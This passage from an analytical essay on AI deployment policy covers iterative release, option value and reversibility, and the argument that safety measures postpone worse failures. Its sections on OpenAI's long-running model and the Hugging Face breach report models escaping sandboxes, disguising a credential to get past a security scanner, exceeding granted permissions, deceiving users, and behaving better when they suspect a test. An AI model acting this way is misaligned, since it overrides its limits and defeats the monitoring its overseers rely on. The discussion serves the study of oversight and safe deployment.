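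Christiano accepts this but rejects the separate claim that developers can't learn anything about alignment before the critical try. A pilot's first landing with passengers is also critical, but it comes after many hours in a simulator. Similarly, researchers can deliberately build small models with bad aims and see whether their methods detect those aims. They can also test how well they understand a model's internal workings, and they know their understanding still falls short of their own standards.

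Christiano thinks the main difficulty is institutional, because a company can see from experiments that these problems remain and build AGI anyway. A reader who broadly agreed with him added that there may be a period in which imperfect tools for understanding and steering models could still help, rather than a single critical try.

Gradual progress in AI gives developers more attempts than a sudden jump would, but the number is still limited. Another commenter on Wentworth's essay pointed out that trial and error may produce a solution only after a given deadline has passed. If AI becomes capable of an irreversible catastrophe in three years and each cycle of release and correction takes six months, developers get six attempts.

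The problem also changes as models improve. Suppose a model starts with 40 serious faults and each cycle removes half of those present. The figures are invented, but they show how much depends on the rate at which new faults appear:

| New faults that each more capable model brings | Faults left after six cycles | Number they approach if the cycles continue |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6 | 0 |
| 2 | 4.6 | 4 |
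| 10 | 20.3 | 20 |

If each cycle introduces ten new faults, further cycles of the same kind barely help. The developer has to find a larger share of the faults in each one, or take smaller steps in capability so that each model introduces fewer. This is one reason to slow development even if gradual deployment is working.

### OpenAI's pause of a long-running model

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) gives a detailed example of the cycle. The company had let some employees use, under monitoring, a new model designed to work alone for very long periods. The model had already disproved a famous conjecture in geometry. Earlier models usually stopped when they met a restriction, but this one often looked for a way around it.

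In one case, OpenAI told the model to post the results of a programming exercise only on the company's internal messaging system, but the exercise's instructions said to post them on GitHub, a public site. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox that was supposed to keep it off the internet, then published the results on GitHub. In another case, a security scanner blocked the model from using a credential, so it disguised the credential and wrote openly that it was doing this to get past the scanner.

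OpenAI's tests before deployment had not revealed this behaviour. The company paused access to the model and made four changes:

- It turned the failures it had observed into new tests.
- It trained the model to remember its instructions during long tasks, since it had tended to lose track of them.
- It added a monitor that follows the whole sequence of a model's actions and can pause the session, because each action in a harmful sequence may look acceptable by itself.
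- It gave users a clearer view of what the model was doing and more control over it.

OpenAI then recreated some of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and the company restored limited access. Several weeks later, it had seen no serious attempt to get around the safeguards.

Here the cycle worked as its supporters hope. OpenAI noticed a new kind of failure, understood it well enough to respond, and made changes before many people had the model. OpenAI had help from the model's openly stated reasons, which a more secretive model would not have provided.

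The harm was also minor, but OpenAI could not reverse it. The company quickly closed the GitHub post, but other participants in the exercise had already read it, and six later record-setting entries credited the model's method. The method was only a faster way to train a small language model, but closing the post would have been just as ineffective if it had described how to make a weapon.

How well the new safeguards worked is also in some doubt. OpenAI judged every action they missed to be of low severity, but one of these was a command that would have shut down every program the model had permission to stop on a shared machine. It did no damage only because it happened to time out, so the lack of damage is weak evidence that the safeguards worked.

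### Harm before release

OpenAI (2026) disclosed that in July 2026 its models broke out of an internal test and into Hugging Face's systems. A research model that the company had never intended to release was mainly responsible. Models can therefore cause harm without being released to the public, and a learning cycle that begins with public release is too late for failures like this.

OpenAI also had warning before the breach. CyberScoop reports that the behaviour behind it had emerged in the company's research environment more than two months earlier, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) gives a similar account. OpenAI published its report on the long-running model only a day before it disclosed its part in the breach. It had deliberately left the safeguards described in that report switched off during the test to measure the models' full hacking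 ability, so it did not apply what it had learned from models in everyday use to models under test.

After the breach, OpenAI extended its monitoring to all the frontier training runs and tests in which it uses reinforcement learning. In August, it estimated that the runs and tests it monitored needed about 20% more computing as a result. When OpenAI replayed the records of the July incident, the new system raised an alarm about 30 minutes after the models escaped and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. This result is weak evidence by itself, because OpenAI designed the system with that incident in mind.

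A better test of the system came in September, when a model in training used a configuration mistake to reach the internet. The monitor flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. OpenAI then stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese technology report. The company had learned from July to notice and respond faster, but its containment had failed again.

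### The decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra

On September 28, OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within the tasks and permissions users had given it, or for accurately telling them what it had done (CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*). ITPro's *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries* adds that the model was reportedly more deceptive than its predecessor.

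Jain described a trade-off between keeping a model within its limits and getting it to persist on difficult tasks, which GPT-6.1 Astra did better than earlier models. Correcting one fault can therefore worsen another, so a developer has to repeat its old tests after every change.

OpenAI found these faults before public release, so the decision shows that a developer can refuse to take the next step. It is less clear whether a developer would refuse if it had more to lose. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra only weeks earlier, so customers already had a recent model. Altman told CNBC that the new model was only slightly worse on some safety tests and that the decision was mostly a matter of extra caution, according to Reporter.gr's *Άλτμαν*. A company might decide differently if its model were much better than its rivals' and the evidence of danger were uncertain.

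For this reason, some outside experts do not want to leave such decisions to developers. Tony Cohn of the Alan Turing Institute welcomed OpenAI's choice but told the BBC that independent, government-approved regulators should also check models, KBC reports. Gina Neff of the University of Cambridge also called independent testing critical. Outside testers would have less reason to favour a release, but they would face the same problem as the company if models behaved differently when tested.

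### Models that suspect a test

A model may behave better when it suspects it is being tested. Suppose it misbehaves in 1% of tasks when it doesn't suspect a test, and never when it does. If it is suspicious in 95% of test cases, it will misbehave in only 0.05% of them, and the developer will underestimate the real rate 20-fold.

A model can suspect it is being tested and still act exactly as it would have otherwise. But if models often suspect tests, a good test result is weaker evidence of good behaviour outside tests.

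OpenAI's training guidelines, published in September, recommend that developers track how often models recognise that they are being tested and set limits beyond which they will not proceed, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. Developers can also make tests more realistic by building them from real tasks, as OpenAI did after its long-running model misbehaved.

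The difficulty of testing strengthens the case for limited, monitored use. A model may be less suspicious during real work, so employees may see behaviour that a test would miss. This advantage disappears if the model suspects that someone is watching its real work too. In the worst case, a model would behave well while it had little power and wait to misbehave until it had more. Each step before then would go smoothly and add to the developer's misplaced confidence, so more cycles of deployment would not solve the problem.

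The failures of 2026 do not seem to have been of that kind. OpenAI concluded that the models in the Hugging Face incident were fixated on solving the test. OpenAI's long-running model described some of its evasions while carrying them out. Faults like these and GPT-4o's flattery appear fairly often, soon after people start using a model, and in records that somebody reads. Gradual deployment and monitoring have so far been good at catching such faults.

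Gradual deployment is less likely to reveal some problems: harms that build up over years, faults that training has taught a model to conceal, and behaviour that appears only when a model is much more capable or knows that nobody is watching. For these, developers need good reasons to trust a model before they take the next step. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes to supply such reasons through safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments about a system's risks. OpenAI admits that it can't yet make them as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants, because each new level of AI capability brings behaviour that is hard to predict.

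## The value of being able to reverse a decision

Discovering that a system is harmful helps only if people can still do something about it. In the 1970s, economists studying whether to build on wild land worked out the value of being able to change course. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) showed that uncertainty about how much a project will harm the environment can be a reason to restrict it. Claude Henry published a closely related result the same year.

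Suppose a government can clear a forest for farming this year or next, and a cleared forest can't be restored. By next year, scientists will know whether the forest contains anything valuable, such as plants that could yield medicines. If the government waits, it can keep the forest if it is valuable and clear it if it isn't, instead of deciding now based on the average of what the forest might be worth.

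Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, gives the benefit of choosing later as

option value = E[max(A, B)] − max(E[A], E[B])

where A and B are next year's uncertain benefits from clearing and from preserving, and E means the average over everything that might happen. The first term is the result of choosing after the facts are in, and the second is the result of choosing before. The difference is never negative, because picking the better option in each case can't do worse on average than picking the same option every time. It also doesn't depend on disliking risk. A government that cares only about average results should still pay something to keep its choice open.

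OECD's *Quasi-option value* names three conditions that must hold for this benefit to exist: the outcome is uncertain, the decision is irreversible, and waiting offers a chance to learn more. Even when all three hold, *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that the prospect of learning doesn't favour caution if people are very unwilling to give up benefits now for larger ones later.

### A two-period example

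The same reasoning applies to an AI system that might turn out to be harmful. In this invented example, full use earns 10 in the first period and limited use earns 4. In the second period, full use earns 20 if the system is harmless and loses 100 if it is harmful, while stopping earns nothing. The system has a 0.2 chance of being harmful, and it causes no harm in the first period.

If full use can't be undone, it continues into the second period whatever people learn:

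10 + 0.8 × 20 − 0.2 × 100 = 10 + 16 − 20 = 6

Limited use leaves the second-period decision open. If the operator learns nothing, full use in the second period is worth 16 − 20 = −4 on average, so the operator should stop and keep the 4 already earned. Irreversible full use is worth 6, so it is better when there is nothing to learn.

Now suppose the operator knows for certain by the second period whether the system is harmful. It goes ahead with a harmless system and stops a harmful one:

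4 + 0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 0 = 20

The information raises the value of limited use from 4 to 20, so the option value is 16. If full use is reversible and the operator learns just as much, full use is better still:

10 + 0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 0 = 26

Being able to undo full use is therefore worth 20, the difference between 26 and 6. Even an operator who learned nothing would gain 4 of this by stopping after the first period and keeping 10 instead of 6. The other 16 comes from the information.

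Real trials miss things. Let *q* be the chance that limited use reveals a harmful system, and assume that it never raises a false alarm. If the operator goes ahead whenever nothing bad has shown up, there are three possible results:

| System | Chance | Second-period result |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 0.8 | 20 |
| Harmful and detected, so the operator stops | 0.2*q* | 0 |
| Harmful and missed | 0.2(1 − *q*) | −100 |

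Adding the 4 from the first period gives

4 + 0.8 × 20 − 0.2(1 − q) × 100 = 4 + 16 − 20 + 20q = 20q

Going ahead after a clean trial makes sense only if 20*q* is at least 4, the amount the operator could keep by stopping, so *q* must be at least 0.2. Limited use is better than irreversible full use when 20*q* is more than 6, so *q* must be above 0.3. A trial that catches a harmful system only a third of the time therefore meets both conditions.

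Below 0.3, the irreversible choice is better in this example, but only because the loss is moderate. If a harmful system caused a loss of 150 instead of 100, irreversible full use would be worth −4, and limited use would be better even if it revealed nothing.

Reversible full use beats limited use by 6, but this advantage is also fragile. It disappears if a harmful system does 30 of damage before the operator stops it, since 0.2 × 30 = 6, or if shutting the system down causes a loss of 30 because customers have come to depend on it. Deploying a hosted model is close to reversible at first, but becomes harder to reverse as customers grow more dependent on it. Publishing a model's weights is irreversible from the start.

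### Learning with time

The example takes *q* as given, but in practice *q* depends on how people learn about harm. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, assume that people learn about harm as time passes, no matter how widely they use the technology. They model an economy of many sectors, each of which can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have many harmful uses, which they call a disaster. The more capable the technology is by then, the greater the damage, and some of the sectors using it can't switch back.

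A sector should adopt the new technology when

gain from using it now > μ × λ × η × loss if the sector is stuck with it

Here μ is the current probability that a disaster is coming, λ is the yearly rate at which it would arrive if it is coming, and η is the chance that the sector can't switch back. Each year without a disaster lowers μ, so more sectors should adopt, starting with those where a disaster would do the least damage.

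Acemoglu and Lensman illustrate this with a 20% initial chance of disaster, an average wait of 20 years if one is coming, and an even chance that a sector gets stuck. Damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output. The old technology improves by 2% a year. Putting these figures into their formula gives the following results for two rates of improvement in the new technology:

| Years without a disaster | Chance that one is still coming | Best share of sectors using the new technology, at 2.6% a year | At 3.8% a year |
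|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 13% | 0% | Under 1% |
| 20 | 8% | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 5% | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 3% | 78% | 30% |

Adoption starts slowly and then speeds up. Every sector has switched after about 40 years when the technology improves more slowly, and after almost 60 when it improves faster. Adoption takes longer in the second case because a faster-improving technology would do more damage if it proved harmful, and because it makes the distant future so valuable that a few years' delay matters little compared with avoiding a permanent mistake.

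This result holds only where the damage would exceed the benefits. In sectors with small potential damage, faster improvement means faster adoption. The 3.8% case is also close to an extreme. The model discounts future output by 4% a year, and the best level of adoption falls to zero as growth approaches that rate. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge huge uncertainty about the values they chose, so the 40 to 60 years are an illustration rather than a forecast. Actual adoption of generative AI has been much faster than that.

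Private firms in this model would adopt the technology too early because they bear only part of the damage. Sectors may also adopt it in the wrong order. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of AI-made disinformation, which could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for social media companies. A separate tax for each sector could correct this, but a government would need to know a lot about each one. A simpler policy lets low-damage sectors choose freely and bars the others from adopting until a set date. Acemoglu and Lensman prove that, when firms ignore part of the damage, some version of this policy is always better than no regulation.

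### Learning through use

In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, Gans (2024) instead assumes that a planner learns about AI's harms through its use. His model has two periods, and the planner decides how widely people use AI in each. If AI is harmful, the chance of discovering this in the first period equals the share of possible use that the planner allows. He compares this with "lab learning", his name for the assumption that Acemoglu and Lensman make.

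Suppose that full use of AI brings a benefit of 1 in each of two periods, and that harmful AI also causes damage of 3 in each. Second-period results count for 90% as much as first-period results. Without learning, the planner should adopt AI only if the chance of harm is below one third. The table shows the best level of first-period use just below and just above that point. The figures for lab learning are based on a 50% chance of detecting harmful AI. All the figures are invented, but they follow the pattern that Gans derives.

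| How the planner learns | Can use be reversed? | Best first-period use if the chance of harm is 30% | If it is 35% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | Either | Full | None |
| Through use | Yes | Full | Full |
| Through use | No | 59% | 46% |
| In the lab | Yes | Full | None |
| In the lab | No | None | None |

When use is reversible and is the only way to learn whether AI is harmful, even a planner who expects AI to do more harm than good should try it. At a 35% chance of harm, full use loses 0.05 on average in the first period (1 − 0.35 × 3). But there is a 65% chance that the planner finds AI harmless and earns 0.9 × 1 in the second period, an average gain of about 0.59, which outweighs the loss.

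When use can't be reversed, the best choice is partial use. If the share of use is *x*, the planner discovers a harmful system with probability *x*, and the discovery protects the share 1 − *x* that has not yet adopted it. The value of learning is therefore proportional to *x*(1 − *x*), which is zero when use is absent or universal and greatest when *x* is one half. Direct benefits raise the best level of use above one half, and direct losses lower it below one half. In *Effet irréversibilité et information endogène*, Charlier similarly argues that the usual reason for holding back genetically modified organisms can disappear if the only way to learn about them is to release them irreversibly.

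Acemoglu and Lensman thus recommend waiting because their model assumes people learn about AI's harms over time whether or not anyone uses it, whereas Gans often recommends moving faster because his assumes they learn only through use. But when Gans's model includes lab learning and irreversible use, he also finds that an optimistic planner should delay. In Project Syndicate's *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, he recommends small-scale experiments while damage can still be limited, which is closer to the partial use in his irreversible case than to the full use in his reversible one.

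The better assumption depends on the harm. Tests before release missed GPT-4o's flattery and the evasions of OpenAI's long-running model, which users and employees later revealed. But testers can find out whether a model can plan laboratory procedures without releasing it to the public, and a public trial could itself cause the harm. Gans expects lab tests to work best where a product behaves much the same in real use. They are weaker where people change their behaviour in response to the product, as when students lose motivation because AI can do their assignments.

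Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, combine learning from use with learning from the passage of time. They assume that a technology can't be scaled back and that a firm, which may know more than the regulator, cares too little about harm to others. Under these assumptions, the regulator best protects against the worst case by capping how far the technology may expand in each period and adjusting the cap as evidence arrives. A firm that expands more slowly than the cap allows doesn't weaken this protection, because slower expansion preserves the option to stop.

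### A definition of reversibility

These models mostly treat reversibility as something a decision either has or lacks. In practice, a system can become harder to control as it grows, even if its off switch still works. *From Emergence to Reversibility* (Han and Boyle, November 2026) proposes a definition of reversibility that allows for this, written for systems in which many AI agents work together.

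First, someone specifies an effect that the system must not produce. The definition then considers every intervention *J* that an authorised supervisor could make at a given moment. An intervention is feasible if

Risk(J) ≤ ε and Service(J) ≥ u

Risk is the worst-case probability that the prohibited effect still occurs within a fixed period after the intervention, given specified ways the agents might adapt. Service is how much useful work the system still does. An intervention is feasible if it keeps risk at or below a ceiling ε and service at or above a floor *u*. A system's growth preserves reversibility if at least one authorised intervention is feasible at every step, though not necessarily the same one each time.

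For example, an insurer might let AI agents handle claims but prohibit payments that no employee has approved. It sets the risk ceiling at 1% and the service floor at 70% of normal work. At first, blocking the agents' payment account cuts the risk to 0.5% and leaves 85% of the work running, so the intervention is feasible. A year later, the agents have learned to arrange payments through a partner company. The insurer can still block the account, but doing so now leaves a 6% risk. Shutting everything down cuts the risk to zero but leaves no service. Unless the insurer has another control that meets both limits, it has lost reversibility in this sense.

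The definition accounts for customers' dependence on the system through the service floor, *u*. If *u* is zero, a reliable shutdown is always enough. As customers come to need the system, *u* rises and rules out shutdown, then the harsher restrictions, even if the system's behaviour has not changed. The definition is hard to apply, however, because the supervisor has to estimate a worst case that includes the agents' attempts to get around the restriction.

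### Competitors, lost benefits and late harms

Acemoglu and Lensman, like Gans, work out the best choice for a single planner who can set the pace for everyone. In practice, each country can let others take the risks and then learn from the results, which Gans notes usually leads to too little experimentation. A country that worries about falling behind may instead adopt a system before it has learned enough.

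A developer that pauses may also lose its lead to a rival. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Li Gan (2026), a different economist from Joshua Gans, models this as a limit on delay. His example uses judgments from the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development. At full speed, developers would need 18 months to go from AI that automates software engineering to AI that outperforms top human experts at nearly everything. A rival could catch up if the leader took 12 months longer than that, so the leader has 30 months in all.

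To keep the monthly risk of losing control of AI below a set ceiling, safety research must cut the danger from the final model about 57-fold, which means halving it 5.8 times. With all computing power devoted to safety, each halving takes 2.9 months, so the full reduction takes about 17 months. If safety research were half as productive, it would take about 34 months, and no policy could meet both the ceiling and the deadline. Nobody has measured how productive this research is. A developer with time to wait can therefore still gain nothing by waiting, if the research done in that time doesn't make AI safer.

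Waiting also reduces the value customers get from AI services. One of Gan's policies first puts all computing power into safety research, then follows the full-speed path with whatever computing power that path needs. At the lowest productivity for which this policy can keep both promises, the probability of catastrophe is 8%, compared with 75% at full speed. But customers lose all of the value they would have got in the first two years, and 13% of it over five years. These percentages depend on the forecasters' judgments, but they show why a measure whose effect on customers looks small over five years may face strong opposition at the start.

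Some losses from waiting are also irreversible. The OECD points out that money spent on cutting emissions can't be recovered, but warming caused by delay can't be undone either. A patient who dies while a useful medical system awaits approval can't benefit from its later release. Estimates of option value should therefore count the irreversible losses from both acting and waiting.

Harms that appear late can also make a system seem safer than it is. The planners in Acemoglu and Lensman's model and in Gans's both grow more confident when nothing goes wrong, which is reasonable only if a harm had a fair chance of appearing. In the two-period example, an operator who thinks that limited use would reveal a harmful system half the time expects to earn 20 × 0.5 = 10 from going ahead. If the harm actually takes longer than the trial to appear, *q* is zero and going ahead earns 0 on average, less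 than the 4 from stopping. Koh and Sanguanmoo point out that some side effects become visible only after a technology has reached a certain scale and enough time has passed, so a trial that is too small or too short would miss them.

### Who decides

Firms have some reasons of their own to keep their options open. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026) models a company that can deploy AI now, run a limited pilot or wait. Rapid progress can make a pilot more valuable. It can also make full deployment less attractive, because the system may soon be out of date. But this company is protecting itself against a bad investment, and it has no similar reason to wait when the losses would fall on other people.

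A government could try to correct this with a tax, but *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) finds that a tax equal to the expected harm does not produce the best result. Developers and regulators may disagree about the risk, and a regulator can't observe what a developer believes. The paper instead proposes that the regulator first choose between immediate release and a restricted trial, then use the results to decide whether the public gets the system or the developer withdraws it. This works only if the regulator can judge the evidence and still has the power to refuse. In the dispute over Fable 5, the government had that power, but it and Anthropic had no shared standard for judging the danger.

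In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock apply option value to governments. They argue that anyone who thinks AI could transform society should want governments to make radical efforts to keep their regulatory choices open. Postponing a law isn't enough to do this, because a government without expert staff or legal powers can't make much use of the evidence when it arrives.

Someone also has to choose the risk ceiling and the service floor, and Han and Boyle note that this choice determines whose risk and whose service count. An insurer might accept a higher risk of wrongful payments to process claims faster, while the customers whose premiums cover the losses might not. If the insurer alone sets the limits, it can make a system count as reversible by raising the ceiling, without gaining more control over the system.

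## Whether safety measures only postpone a worse failure

According to the futility argument, late safety measures change nothing. A stronger claim is that some measures, including early ones, do harm because they prevent small failures and so let AI become powerful enough to cause a much larger one. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne defend this claim in the philosophy paper *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?* (2024). They present their argument partly as a puzzle, in which anyone who finds the conclusion unacceptable has to say which premise is false.

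### The climber and the chalk

An onlooker watches a woman start climbing a cliff and is certain that she will fall before she reaches the top. Four feet off the ground, she asks the onlooker for chalk to climb higher. Without it she will soon fall and break a few bones. With it she will fall from higher up and may die, so the onlooker should not give her the chalk.

The argument about AI has four premises:

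1. A safety failure is certain to happen.
2. The more powerful people expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse they should expect the result to be.
3. Safety measures raise the expected power of AI at its first failure.
4. People should not do what they expect to make things worse.

Cappelen and colleagues use "failure" to mean something like an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths. The second premise is about averages. If there are spikes and pillows at the foot of the cliff, some high falls will do less damage than some low ones, but the chalk is still a bad idea if high falls are worse on average.

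Safety measures that fit these premises are harmful. The chalk causes a worse fall by preventing the early one, whereas useless chalk would leave the climber to fall from the same height. A developer therefore can't answer the argument by showing that a safety measure prevents accidents.

The argument does not cover every safety measure. Cappelen and colleagues exempt sterilising surgical instruments, for example, because it doesn't make the instruments more dangerous over time. Screening DNA orders seems similarly exempt because it doesn't help anyone build a stronger model. Cappelen and colleagues also accept that if there is a limit to how bad a fall can be, the argument applies only up to the height at which a fall might be fatal.

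### How reliable a measure has to be

Suppose that failure without a measure is certain and costs 1, while failure with the measure costs 9 because AI is more powerful by then. If *p* is the chance that AI ever fails with the measure in place, the measure pays when

9 × p < 1

so *p* must be below one in nine, or about 11%. A measure that leaves a 20% chance of failure has an expected cost of 1.8, which is worse than having no measure, even though it prevents failure four times out of five. At 10% the expected cost is 0.9, and the measure is just worthwhile. The first premise sets *p* at 1, so the measure raises the cost from 1 to 9.

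The word "ever" makes the standard demanding. To keep the total chance below one in nine over a century, the yearly chance must be below about one in 850. Over a thousand years, it must be below about one in 8,500.

Optimists, as Cappelen and colleagues call them, reject the first premise and expect safety to improve faster than danger grows. The paper gives three reasons to doubt this. First, every safety mechanism depends at some point on fallible people or devices, such as a regulator or an off switch, which limits how reliable it can be. Second, near-perfect safety requires precision, which gets harder to achieve as the margin for error shrinks, while causing damage requires hardly any. Third, developers may use AI to improve safety, but safety and danger will not advance at the same pace. Even if safety is usually ahead, a single period in which it falls behind could cause a disaster,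 and the later that happens, the worse the disaster will be.

These are good reasons to doubt that *p* can stay close to zero for thousands of years. They don't show that it must exceed one in nine over a shorter period, and the paper does not measure the reliability of any real safeguard. The value of *p* depends heavily on whether separate safeguards share weaknesses. If three layers each fail 20% of the time and fail independently, all three fail together only 0.8% of the time. If they fail because of the same flaw, all three fail together 20% of the time, which is above the break-even point of one in nine. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) identifies possible flaws of this kind, such as a model that pretends to share its developers' aims.

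Cappelen and Hawthorne, two of the three philosophers, treat the worst failures as uncertain in a paper with Goldstein. *AI Survival Stories* describes four ways humanity could survive: science stalls, governments ban dangerous research, powerful AI has no goal that requires destroying people, or people can detect and disable AI that does. If each has a 10% chance of working when the previous ones have failed, the chance of destruction is 0.9⁴, or about 66%. If each has a 50% chance, it is about 6%. This doesn't contradict the climbing argument, because an event that kills 10,000 people is far more likely than the end of humanity. But the argument's first premise is easiest to believe for smaller failures, while the danger of using safety measures to postpone failure comes mostly from the largest ones.

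Svarc argues that the case for expecting destructive conflict between powerful AI and people is unsubstantiated. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne reply that they only claimed there are reasons to lower the estimated chance that efforts to give AI harmless goals will succeed, not that they had proved those efforts will fail.

### Softening the fall

Another response is mitigation, which means accepting that AI will fail and reducing the damage, as a net or cushions would for the climber. In the numerical example, a measure that cut the damage of the later failure from 9 to 0.5 would be worthwhile even if that failure were certain.

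Cappelen and colleagues do not object to ordinary mitigation, such as developing an antiviral drug against a virus that an AI system is about to release. They doubt that mitigation can handle the largest failures, because it, too, relies on fallible people and cannot bring back the dead. They also warn that it may change when failures happen. If damage grows with the square of time, a failure in year 5 does 25 units of damage. A measure that makes failure equally likely in year 2 or year 8 keeps the average date at year 5 but raises the average damage to (4 + 64) ÷ 2 = 34 units.

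This holds only if damage grows at an increasing rate and the measure spreads out the dates. A hospital's offline backups, for instance, have no obvious effect on when a model first causes a disaster. The paper also describes a mixed case, in which handles fixed to the cliff help the climber get higher but also give her something to grab as she falls. Such a measure could be worthwhile even though it makes the fall longer.

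### Counting what happens after the first failure

The argument compares first failures, but people care about total harm. Cappelen and colleagues call replies based on this point "holism" and consider three of them.

One version of the argument is that the benefits of more powerful AI could outweigh the eventual disaster. If a measure allows extra years of use worth *B*, it is worthwhile when 9*p* is less than 1 + *B*, where *p* is the probability of failure. If failure is certain, *B* must exceed 8. Cappelen and colleagues consider this a gamble on highly speculative benefits, since an AI that could cure cancer could also create a terrible virus.

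Another version concerns people who think they have passed the point of no return. A terrorist plans to destroy a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000, then a city of 400,000. Only the village can be saved. Saving it makes the first successful attack 15 times as deadly, but reduces total deaths from 432,000 to 430,000. Saving the village is clearly right, so a measure can be worth taking even if it doesn't prevent the worst disasters.

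Cappelen and colleagues accept this verdict but doubt that AI is a similar case. Losing the village might lead the town to protect itself. In the example, letting the village burn would save lives on average if it lowered the chance of losing the town by more than 2,000 ÷ 30,000, or 6.7 percentage points. For the city, half a percentage point would be enough. They add that preventing accidents could make AI seem safe, attract investment and bring the final disaster closer.

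According to the remaining version of holism, a serious first failure may teach people more than a mild one, as a broken ankle might make a climber more careful than a bruise would. Cappelen and colleagues answer that if chalk is bad for one climb, it is bad for every climb, and that people may not learn fast enough to keep up with AI. In a footnote, they consider whether a severe failure would end all climbing forever, while a mild one would not. They think this idea is somewhat naive but admit they have no decisive argument against it.

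Small failures can teach too, and this is the best case for withholding the chalk. Let *s* be the chance of a large failure if a measure prevents the small one, and *r* the chance of a large failure after a small one has taught people something. The expected cost is 9*s* with the measure and 1 + 9*r* without it, so the measure pays when

s − r < 1/9

With *s* at 50%, the measure costs 4.5 on average. Doing without it costs the following:

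| Chance of a large failure after a small one | Expected cost without the measure | Is the measure worthwhile? |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (people learn nothing) | 5.5 | Yes |
| 40% | 4.6 | Yes, barely |
| 30% | 3.7 | No |
| 0% (the danger ends for good) | 1 | No |

The original break-even calculation applies to the last case, in which the small failure ends the danger. That fits a climber who gives up after breaking her leg, but AI developers usually continue after a failure. After one of its most capable models reached the internet in September 2026, OpenAI stopped training and testing those models for 11 days, then resumed.

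People can also learn from a failure without suffering its full harm. A monitor that stops a model halfway through a harmful act still shows the developer what the model was trying to do. OpenAI learned this way from its long-running model when it turned evasions that did little damage into new tests. None of those incidents came close to causing 10,000 deaths, so developers can learn a good deal before AI fails in the paper's sense. But someone still has to investigate the incidents. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) stresses that collecting incident reports doesn't reduce risk by itself, and describes the analysis of incidents' causes as still in its early stages.

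### Accidents as warnings

Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne published the climbing argument in *Philosophical Studies* in 2025, and the University of Hong Kong's record of the article lists no Scopus citations. Critics have engaged more with *AI Survival Stories*, which makes a related argument. In its main example, a safety technology stops an AI system from destroying a small city. Nobody sees a reason to halt development, and a later system gets around the same technology and destroys humanity. The paper therefore suggests working on "accident leveraging", which means using an accident or near miss to win support for a ban on dangerous research.

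Sterri and Skjelbred, in *Automation and Its Discontents*, doubt that it is permissible to make serious accidents more likely for the sake of a ban that may never come or may prove unnecessary. They also doubt that the plan would work. Companies could present a small accident as a fixable fault, and a very large one might come too late. A deceptive AI might cause no accidents until it was strong enough to take over. Preventing minor accidents can also teach people how to prevent major ones.

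Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne answer that they support making better use of accidents that happen, not causing accidents or allowing them in the morally relevant sense. This removes much of the ethical objection, but also much of the conflict between their position and ordinary safety work. A developer can try to prevent every accident while campaigners prepare a law to propose after the next one.

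Accidents may not change much anyway. *AI Survival Stories* points out that cars kill more than a million people a year and continue to get bigger. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race in which the winner takes nearly everything. A disaster makes both leading and following look more dangerous, so it barely changes the choice between them. Developers who each think they are safer than their rivals may even speed up. In this model, a disaster works as a warning only if it changes what the racers stand to gain or lose, for instance by leading governments to impose liability. If accidents do change little, *r* stays close to *s*, and preventing the small failure is worthwhile.

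Waiting for an accident is also risky because dependence on AI grows in the meantime. Sterri and Skjelbred would rather use anger at job losses to win a ban, and think rapid automation might help. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne reply that AI becomes harder to get rid of as the economy uses it more widely. Their own plan to wait for an accident has the same problem, since an accident after wide deployment may convince people of the danger just when AI has become hardest to give up.

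### Which measures work like chalk

The third premise is plausible for measures that make AI easier to sell. Sterri and Skjelbred note that training on human feedback, developed partly for safety, has arguably been crucial to making models useful and commercially successful. Wei Dai (2025) argues more generally, in *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems*, that company leaders and officials hold back a system while they can see unsolved problems, so solving the visible ones brings deployment forward and leaves less time for problems they don't understand. He concludes that making obscure problems visible is better than solving obvious ones.

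One commenter doubted that visible problems stop leaders from deploying AI. About a week after xAI's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler", the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with the company. If leaders deploy AI despite visible problems, solving those problems makes the AI safer without bringing deployment forward. Dai also reports Paul Christiano's counterargument that researchers may have to solve some visible problems before they can tackle harder ones.

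The effect of a safety measure also depends on who adopts it. *Technical AI Safety Research Plausibly Increases P(doom) Absent Vastly More Advocacy* raises the concern that cautious companies will pay for safety and lose investment to reckless ones. The essay also describes a more hopeful scenario, in which regulators enforce safety checks on every company and failed checks slow development. The research could be the same in both cases, but enforcement gives researchers more time to solve the remaining problems.

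### Limits on capability and the case for halting

A measure is less like chalk if it comes with a limit on how powerful AI may become. If failure without the measure is still certain and costs 1, the break-even point depends on the cost of failure at the limit:

| Cost of failure with the measure | The measure pays if the chance of ever failing is below |
|---|---|
| 9 | 11% |
| 3 | 33% |
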